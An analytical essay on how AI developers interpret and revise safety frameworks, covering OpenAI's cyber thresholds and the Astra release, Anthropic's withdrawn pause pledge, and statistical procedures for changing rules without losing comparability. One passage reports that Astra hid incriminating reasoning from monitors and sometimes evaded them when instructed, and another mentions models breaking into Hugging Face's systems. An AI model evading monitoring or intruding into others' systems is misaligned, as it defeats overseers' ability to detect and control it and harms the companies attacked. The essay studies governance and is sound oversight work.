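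In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. A dispute followed over whether the framework required the safeguards for that level.

The row for High cybersecurity requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, before using the model widely inside the company. It explains the danger by describing a model that can get around the company's technical controls and can also act for long periods without human direction. The row can therefore be read strictly, so that a High rating alone triggers the safeguards, or narrowly, so that they are required only if the model also has that autonomy.

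The narrow reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that cannot work alone is unlikely to carry out a long attack, but the strict reading fits the wording better, because the requirement is not limited to models that can work alone. The two readings may differ less in practice than they seem to, because OpenAI allows a developer to meet the requirement by establishing that a model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm. Under the strict reading, OpenAI would have had to make that case and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group.

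It was also unclear what "treating" a model as High involved. In its May 2026 document, OpenAI said it had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. This caution has little effect unless the label brings the same duties as a confirmed result.

OpenAI could have amended the High definition before the launch to specify whether autonomy is a condition, and anyone could then have seen the change. When a company instead chooses between two readings of the same text, only people who compare the text with the company's actions can see the choice. The May document repeats the main parts of the definition without specifying whether autonomy is a condition.

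### Astra reaches the Critical level

The first real test of the definition of Critical came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training, put its largest planned training run on hold, and announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It said it was changing its approach because of the Astra results and an incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

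On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August. It released Astra two days later.

OpenAI applied its definition of Critical firmly. The wording in its September announcement was almost the same as in April 2025, so the company had not raised the threshold to keep Astra below it. Its published evidence included new attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system. To avoid a Critical rating, OpenAI could have argued that these were too few to count as "many" critical systems, but it did not.

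OpenAI had been much less clear about the safeguards for Critical models. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The framework described the safeguards for High models in detail, but for Critical models it required only a halt until OpenAI had specified some. The governance document of May 2026 repeated the Critical definition as its top cyber level, again without specific safeguards. OpenAI therefore set the safety standard for Astra after it knew that Astra might have to meet it.

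The text does not make clear whether OpenAI obeyed the halt rule, because it does not define when the rule took effect or what counts as specifying safeguards. If the 7 August announcement triggered the rule, strict compliance meant stopping all development of Astra until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI paused a significant number of projects but continued others under tighter controls. It could argue that it had specified those controls by then, or that the rule applied only once it had confirmed the result in September.

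Without this standard, outsiders cannot easily judge the release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra would have met a pass mark of 90% set in advance, but not one of 95%. OpenAI also relies on other protections, so this figure alone should not have decided the release, but the company published no pass mark for the combined protections either.

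Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another safeguard, the monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI had made this monitoring central to its new controls. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged this acceptable partly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. A standard written before August might have allowed this trade-off, or it might have required that neither measure get worse.

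OpenAI reported that the pause and the new controls caused great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power of the work it covered. The threshold made the company slow down, but OpenAI was still free to decide what conditions would allow it to speed up again.

### The rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes a full rewrite of a safety framework that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI's own announcement was milder, promising to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. According to Axios, the company said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that outside organisations would take part in the revision, and that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for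 the framework in July, a month before it announced the change.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by mid-November 2026, and it released Astra under the existing one. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company's practice had changed. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

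These are stricter practices, and OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company can therefore be cautious without a finished set of rules, but outsiders cannot check its decisions against a standard they have not seen. Also, according to the post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, whereas the 2025 framework requires the group to review every covered release. The blog post may just be less exact than a policy, and the new framework should show whether the group's role has shrunk.

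### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to what its models can do, and OpenAI's framework cites the policy as a parallel for some of OpenAI's own procedures. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, withdrew that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and that it had made the change to avoid slowing development.

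The case for the change is that a pause by one company may do little good if others carry on, because the careful company loses influence over how the technology develops and the world gets the dangerous model anyway. The objection is that the new condition will often not be met when a pause would matter most. At most one company can have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted this rule, no more than one would pause, and in a close race none would.

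OpenAI's clause on rivals depends on whether another company has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which outsiders may be able to check. A company's lead over its rivals is harder to verify, because companies keep their best models private for months. Anthropic would have to estimate its own position, and an estimate that the race is close would free it from a burdensome obligation.

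OpenAI has since proposed common limits for the industry. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold, so that careful companies did not lose out commercially. This would reduce the pressure that led both companies to write exceptions for competition. The proposal also calls for regularly revising some limits, so someone would still have to decide whether each revision was justified.

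### Learning from evidence or escaping a limit

Companies wrote their first frameworks before they had much experience with the models those frameworks would govern, and they have presumably learned something since. But a company that wants to escape a limit can also claim that it is changing the limit because of what it has learned. Outsiders can rarely observe the motive, so they have to rely on facts about the revision itself.

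A change to a danger threshold is more suspect if the company already knew how its model had tested against the old one. A change made long before any model comes near the threshold is unlikely to be an excuse, although developers can often forecast what their next model will be able to do. The direction of the change also matters, because making rules stricter seldom helps a company launch a model. Loosening a rule is not proof of bad faith, since the old one may have been too strict. A single revision can tighten some clauses and loosen others, so readers have to check each one.

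It also matters who approved the change and whether the company published the model's results under both the old and new rules. Publishing both is the most useful of these tests because it shows everyone whether the model passed only because the rule changed. If the model passes under both rules, the company's motive for the revision hardly matters to the decision about that model.

| OpenAI's change or decision | Relevant result already known? | Direction | Result under the old rule |
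|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping persuasion, April 2025 | No model over the limit, by OpenAI's account | Looser | Framework no longer requires one |
| Exception for rivals, April 2025 | No, but High models were close | Looser, with conditions | OpenAI must announce any adjustment |
| Reading of the High cyber row, February 2026 | Yes | Looser on the narrow reading | Depends on the reading |
| Safeguards for Critical models, August–September 2026 | Yes | Stricter than before | No Critical standard existed |

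OpenAI seems to have dropped persuasion more because its priorities changed than to avoid an unfavorable result. It wrote in the same document that its models had so far been safe to release in every area it tracked. But it could have kept publishing persuasion scores with little effort, which would have shown whether later models crossed the old threshold.

The Astra decision is harder to classify. OpenAI tightened its controls and applied the definition against its own commercial interest, which supports the view that the company was learning. But it decided what would count as sufficient when it already knew which model had to pass and was preparing to release that model. An update in May, when OpenAI published its governance document, would have avoided that problem.

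OpenAI does poorly on how it approves changes to its rules. Under the 2025 framework, these changes go through the same process as release decisions, so the chief executive has the final say on both. The chief executive also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, or designates someone to do so, and the group cannot block a decision. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require its consent. The governance document is somewhat stricter because it requires OpenAI to present material changes to a board committee and publish its reasons within 30 days.

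Anthropic's change clearly loosened a rule. To find out whether Anthropic made it to avoid a pause, outsiders would need to know how close any model was to requiring one in February 2026. Each time Anthropic continues development under the new condition, it could also state whether the old pledge would have required it to stop. When OpenAI publishes its rewritten framework, it could similarly judge Astra and later models under the 2025 text as well.

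## Procedures for revising fixed rules without losing comparability

A company can judge a model under both the old and new rules only if it has kept the old rules, the cases and the judge it used. Most of that preparation has to happen before the system is deployed. Some of the procedures have been used in medicine for decades, while others are only proposals.

### A pilot that has to end

The first step is a grading pilot, during which reviewers can change the definitions freely. Tempest-Walters includes such a pilot in a proposal to monitor professional uses of AI much as health agencies monitor disease. The team revises its scoring guide until it meets preset thresholds. The 2025 version of the proposal treated an intraclass correlation of 0.7 between automated and expert scores as good enough for immediate use.

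There is still little evidence for this procedure. In 2025, one ophthalmologist checked the automated scores for three AI-written treatment recommendations and agreed with eight of the nine scores. The disagreement was useful because the scorer had rated a recommendation for laser treatment as fully in line with guidelines, while the ophthalmologist wanted to assess the patient's risk first. But three cases are weak evidence of reliability. Even if the expert and the scorer agreed on only 37% of cases in the long run, they would agree on all three about one time in twenty. A 2026 revision adds a demonstration with 19 short case descriptions.

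Revising a guide until it passes also makes it more likely that a poor guide will pass by chance. Suppose the health company requires reviewers to match the expert label in at least 16 of 19 pilot cases, but reviewers using its definition would match the label in only 70% of cases in the long run. That definition has a 13% chance of passing one round. If the company rewrites it four times without improving it, and tests each version on 19 new cases, the chance that at least one of the five versions passes is 51%. With 200 cases in each round and a pass mark of 160, the chance over five rounds stays below 1%. The company should therefore set the number of cases and the number of attempts before the pilot starts. It should also decide what to do if no version passes, such as having clinicians review every case the definition might cover.

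Changing a definition before anyone has counted cases under it does not reduce comparability. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how New York revised its RAISE Act, a law on AI safety. An earlier version tied reportable incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, which should make reports from the two states easier to compare.

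### Dated records and file fingerprints

After the pilot, the company needs a record of the rules that nobody can edit unnoticed. It can put the definitions, thresholds, judge's instructions, sampling code and anchor set into one file and compute the file's hash, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character string for a file of any length. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

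The company publishes a hash of the frozen file on the day of the freeze. A year later, an auditor can compute the hash of the file the company hands over and check that it matches the published one. This also eases the conflict between commitment and secrecy, because the company can publish the hash of its test conversations without showing them to the engineers.

A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed, so its date has to come from a source the company doesn't control, such as a public register. A dishonest company could also publish hashes of several different rulebooks and later produce the most convenient one, unless it has to list them all in one place. If the rulebook names a vendor's judge model, the vendor can still change that model without changing the file's hash.

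Software developers have long used hashes to check that a download is intact, and Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies store monitoring records in a form that reveals unauthorised changes. In *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries*, Shen and Zhong (2026) tested software that corrects errors in quantum computers. They recorded the plan for each confirmatory experiment before writing the code to run it, and recorded every later correction beside the results it affected. One preregistered check exposed a problem, and they disclose that the published figures come from the repaired comparison.

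Their paper also offers a way to record what a rule covers. Software developers can claim a property in their documentation, disclaim it or leave it unmentioned, and a tester can fail the software only on a property they claimed. For the nine configurations that Shen and Zhong examined, they found answers in the documentation to only 4 of 54 questions about such properties. The health company could state for each kind of failure whether its definitions include it, deliberately exclude it or have not considered it. If the rules do not mention omissions, for example, managers can later claim that omissions were always out of scope.

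### Contracts with rules for reopening them

A frozen record can also state when the company will reconsider it. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, use what they call a frozen evaluation contract to decide whether an addition to a supply-chain planning system is worth keeping. Before the evaluation, the contract fixes:

- the objective and the baseline for comparison;
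- the information the system may use and the conditions it will operate in;
- how large a benefit or harm must be to matter, and how much uncertainty is acceptable;
- who owns the decision, and the rules for reassessing it.

In tests on past sales data from retailers, a cost difference counted only if it exceeded 1% of the reference cost. One planning method lowered costs in several settings with long delivery times but raised them by 7.6% in one with tight capacity. The contract led to a "conditional" verdict with a risk warning, so a company would try the method only where delivery times were long and keep the old one elsewhere.

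The completed record lists fading benefits, harmful drift and disproportionate upkeep as reasons to restrict, redesign or retire the method. It gives no numbers for these, so someone would still have to decide whether a benefit had faded enough to justify acting. Xu and colleagues showed that a team can follow such a contract, but they did not compare that team with one working without a contract. For advanced AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also recommends setting criteria before the assessment begins, including criteria for accepting a risk and for deciding whether to deploy.

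### A category for what does not fit

During the freeze, the judge will encounter failures that no definition covers. If the judge has to choose from a fixed list, it will put them in the nearest category or mark them as harmless. An "unclassified" category lets the judge report them without anyone amending the rules.

The judge should still rate the severity of an unclassified case on the general scale, from mild harm to death. A severe case then counts towards the pause rule on the day it occurs, even if the company needs a month to name the failure. The list of failure types can stay fixed because the severity scale also covers unexpected failures.

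Someone also has to read the unclassified cases. Catch-all categories are standard in medical coding, but they can collect so many different cases that they are no longer informative. Sidhu and colleagues note that a system for classifying incidents by AI method, if it predated the transformer (the design behind current language models), would now put most incidents under "other". The company could require a clinician to read every severe unclassified case within a day and the rest within a week, and call a review after, say, three similar cases.

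The category only catches failures that the judge notices. The company can test the judge by planting a few invented failures of unlisted kinds and checking whether it flags them. The company also needs reports from sources other than the judge. In a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, Yan and colleagues found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues allow companies to filter duplicate and low-priority alerts, but would forbid filters that hide new types of anomaly.

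### Estimating how much is still unseen

The log of incidents can also show roughly how often new types will appear. Alan Turing devised the method during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate says that the chance that the next incident belongs to an unseen type is about

number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of incidents.

If the company has logged 200 incidents, and 12 of them belong to types seen only once, about 6% (12/200) of further incidents will be of types it has not seen before.

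To see why, imagine removing one of the 200 incidents at random and checking whether its type appears among the other 199. The type is missing only if the removed incident is one of the 12 whose type occurred only once, which happens 6% of the time. The next incident will be compared with 200 earlier ones instead of 199, so its chance of being a new type is also about 6%.

A log of this size gives an imprecise estimate. If 8 other types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 11%. The estimate also requires independent incidents from a stable mix. An update that lets the assistant order refills changes the mix, so the company would then have to start a new count.

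Reports of the same fault are rarely independent. Suppose 60 of the 200 incidents came from one software bug on one afternoon, and nothing else of that type occurred. If the company counts them as a single incident, it has 141 incidents and 13 types seen once, and the estimate rises to 9%. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem, but the company can choose its own rule before the freeze. It must also fix how finely reviewers divide types, because reviewers who put every odd case into a broad existing type will push the estimate towards zero.

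Even an accurate estimate doesn't measure how severe the unseen types are. If 6 of 30 severe incidents belong to types seen once, the estimate for severe incidents is 20%, which matters more than the 6% for all incidents. The method is well established in ecology and linguistics, but AI incident logs often violate its assumptions, so the company should treat the result as a reason to investigate further. If the estimate rises, that is a good reason to bring the next review forward. A low estimate is weak reassurance because it covers only the kinds of incident that reach the log.

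### Scoring the same conversations twice

When the company changes a definition, it should score one set of conversations under both versions. Suppose it randomly samples 1,000 conversations that users complained about. The old rules give 12 severe cases, and the new rules, which also count omissions, give 18. Three months later, the company scores another 1,000 such conversations under the new rules and finds 20.

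| Comparison | Earlier count | Later count | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules against new rules | 12 | 20 | 67% |
| New rules throughout | 18 | 20 | 11% |

Most of the apparent rise comes from the new definition. The remaining 11% could easily be chance, since a difference of two cases is small for counts of this size.

Double scoring is established practice in health statistics. When the United States adopted a new classification of causes of death in 1999, the National Center for Health Statistics coded deaths from 1996 under both systems. The new system assigned about 30% fewer of these deaths to influenza and pneumonia and about 55% more to Alzheimer's disease. Without the double coding, readers could have mistaken these differences for real changes in the number of people dying from each cause.

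A company can convert later figures using the ratio of the new count to the old, here 18/12 = 1.5, but a ratio from so few cases is rough. If the new rules kept all 12 old cases and added 6, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 2.3. A model judge could score a whole week's traffic under both rules. If it found 400 severe cases under the old rules and 600 under the new, the interval would narrow to about 1.4 to 1.6.

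The ratio also goes out of date when the mix of errors changes. Suppose the later count of 20 consists of 10 harmful statements and 10 omissions. The count under the old rules would then have fallen from 12 to 10, while omissions rose from 6 to 10. Dividing 20 by 1.5 would give an estimate of about 13 for the old count, wrongly showing a rise. The company should therefore report the two groups separately and keep scoring a sample under the old rules for some months after the change.

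Some revisions need no conversion. In the revised version of Tempest-Walters' proposal, a category that splits in two keeps a parent category, whose total continues the old series. If "wrong dose" becomes "dose too high" and "dose too low", the company can add the two and compare the sum with last year's figure. This works only if the two new categories together cover exactly what the old one covered. A change that moves cases between severity levels still needs double scoring.

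If the judge changes at the same time as the rules, the result is harder to interpret. The company can separate the two effects by having both the old and new judges score the sample under both sets of rules. If the judges are people, the company should collect the scores under the old rules before it teaches anyone the new ones, because reviewers who have learned to notice omissions may not be able to ignore them. Tempest-Walters also requires a new check of the judge before a revised guide is used.

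Continuous revision would make this much harder. In the 2025 version of the proposal, the scoring software learns from experts' decisions and from outcomes. It might start rating a heavy smoker's eight-week cough as high risk rather than medium, which is probably better medicine. But each such change would slightly alter the number of high-risk cases. A company could instead collect the proposed changes, apply them together on one date and do the double scoring once.

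### Who may change a rule, and how fast

The company can make most amendments at reviews held at fixed intervals, using the review-interval model to help choose the interval. At each review, it goes through the unclassified cases, the reviewers' objections and the latest check of the judge. As in the opening example, amendments apply only to later weeks.

Urgent additions need a faster procedure. Kydland and Prescott's argument justifies restraint only on changes that relax a rule. One proposal therefore lets the safety officer tighten a rule at once but requires a delay of, say, 60 days and approval from someone outside the company to loosen one. The case for this is mainly theoretical, and a company that adopted it for AI risk definitions would be using a procedure without a track record.

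The main objection is that false alarms also do harm. Suppose a user falls ill after the assistant discusses painkillers and alcohol, and the safety officer starts counting as severe every reply that mentions both without a warning. The new rule flags 3 more conversations in 10,000, nearly all harmless, which raises the weekly rate from 4 to 7. The assistant goes offline, and people lose a service that might have sent some of them to a doctor. If loosening a rule takes 60 days, one hasty amendment could keep the assistant offline that long. Staff who have seen this happen may also hesitate to tighten a rule that needs it.

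The company can reduce the damage by giving emergency additions a milder effect at first. Clinicians would read all of the roughly 300 conversations flagged each week, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. Only the cases they confirmed would count towards the pause. The addition would expire at the next scheduled review unless the reviewers kept it. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to set tolerances for both false alarms and missed incidents, because staff who see too many false alarms stop paying attention to real ones.

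It can also be hard to tell whether an amendment tightens or loosens a rule, since many do both. Double scoring can test this. If any case in the sample drops to a lower severity level or is no longer counted, the part of the amendment that caused the change loosens the rule and has to wait.

### Amendments in trials, drug safety and medical devices

Investigators may amend a clinical trial while it is running, but only before they know which treatment is working better. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the investigators know who received the drug. The international guideline on trial statistics, ICH E9 (1998), allows investigators to update the analysis plan after reviewing the blinded data. They must finalise the plan before they break the blind, and record both dates.

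Suppose investigators in a blinded drug trial expected 60 heart attacks and see 30. They can conclude that the trial is too small and extend it. But they do not know whether the two groups had 15 heart attacks each or 5 and 25, so they cannot easily choose a change that favours the drug. An AI company could copy this by showing the people who amend its definitions a mixture of conversations from several versions of the assistant, without the version labels or the current weekly count. The blinding would be weaker than in a trial, because staff may recognise a version's style or hear that the count is near the limit. Trial investigators also have to declare their amendments, which Goldacre and colleagues found they often failed to do.

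Drug regulators need terms that stay usable for decades. Companies report side effects using MedDRA, an international medical dictionary whose maintainers publish a new version every March and September. Users propose changes, and a central organisation decides on them. Larger structural changes appear only in the March version. When one of the most detailed terms goes out of use, the maintainers mark it "non-current" instead of deleting it, so that old reports remain readable. A company running a long trial can stay with one version or recode its earlier reports, provided it documents which version it used.

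MedDRA's maintainers have also added terms in an emergency. In April 2020, they reissued a version that was about a month old with new terms for COVID-19, so that companies did not have to wait until September. New terms can still disturb a trend, because when a more specific term appears, coders stop using the general one for those cases. The general term's count then falls even though patients have the same side effects as before.

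The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each update passes the tests in the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application. Congress put this procedure into law in December 2022.

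Such a plan lets the device change while the criteria for accepting changes stay fixed. The health company could do the same for its judge model by agreeing in advance with an outside reviewer that it may adopt a new version if that version matches the clinicians' labels on a stated share of severe and borderline cases. Any other change would go to the reviewer. The FDA's authorisation shows that the agency found a plan acceptable, but a record of safe updates under that plan would be stronger evidence.

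### Recalibrating without moving the limit

Proposals for AI incidents allow more frequent changes. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies recalibrate their detection thresholds, statistical baselines and alert triggers at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, changes to safety filters and large shifts in use. They also recommend logging and validating each decision. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers update their risk thresholds after significant findings from open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for dangers without a fixed list. It also suggests setting some thresholds on real incidents after deployment, in case the earlier estimates were too optimistic.

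| Procedure | What can change | Who decides | Main safeguard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial amendment before unblinding | Outcomes and analysis | Investigators, under outside oversight | They do not know which change favours the drug | Established |
| MedDRA version | Medical terms | Central organisation | Old terms remain, and users document the version | Established |
| FDA change control plan | The device | Manufacturer, within the authorised plan | Each update must pass tests set in advance | In use |
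| Recalibration in Sidhu and colleagues | Detection thresholds, baselines and alert triggers | The organisation | Logged and validated decisions | Proposed |

Frequent recalibration suits a detector like Shire and Kim's, where resetting the threshold after an update keeps the rule's meaning the same. Recalibrating an action threshold to recent results is much riskier. If the health company set its limit each quarter at 25% above the previous quarter's rate, and the true rate rose by 20% a quarter, the rate could more than double in a year without crossing the limit.

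| Quarter | Severe cases per 10,000 | Recalibrated limit | Original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 5.0 |

After a year, the rate has more than doubled without triggering a pause, although the original limit would have stopped the assistant in the third quarter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of the same effect across the industry, where shifting baselines could let absolute risk grow undetected. Logging each recalibration would not prevent this, because each one looks reasonable compared with the last. The company can recalibrate its detectors every month, but it should keep the limit at 5 per 10,000 and treat any proposal to raise it as a loosening that needs the delay and outside approval.
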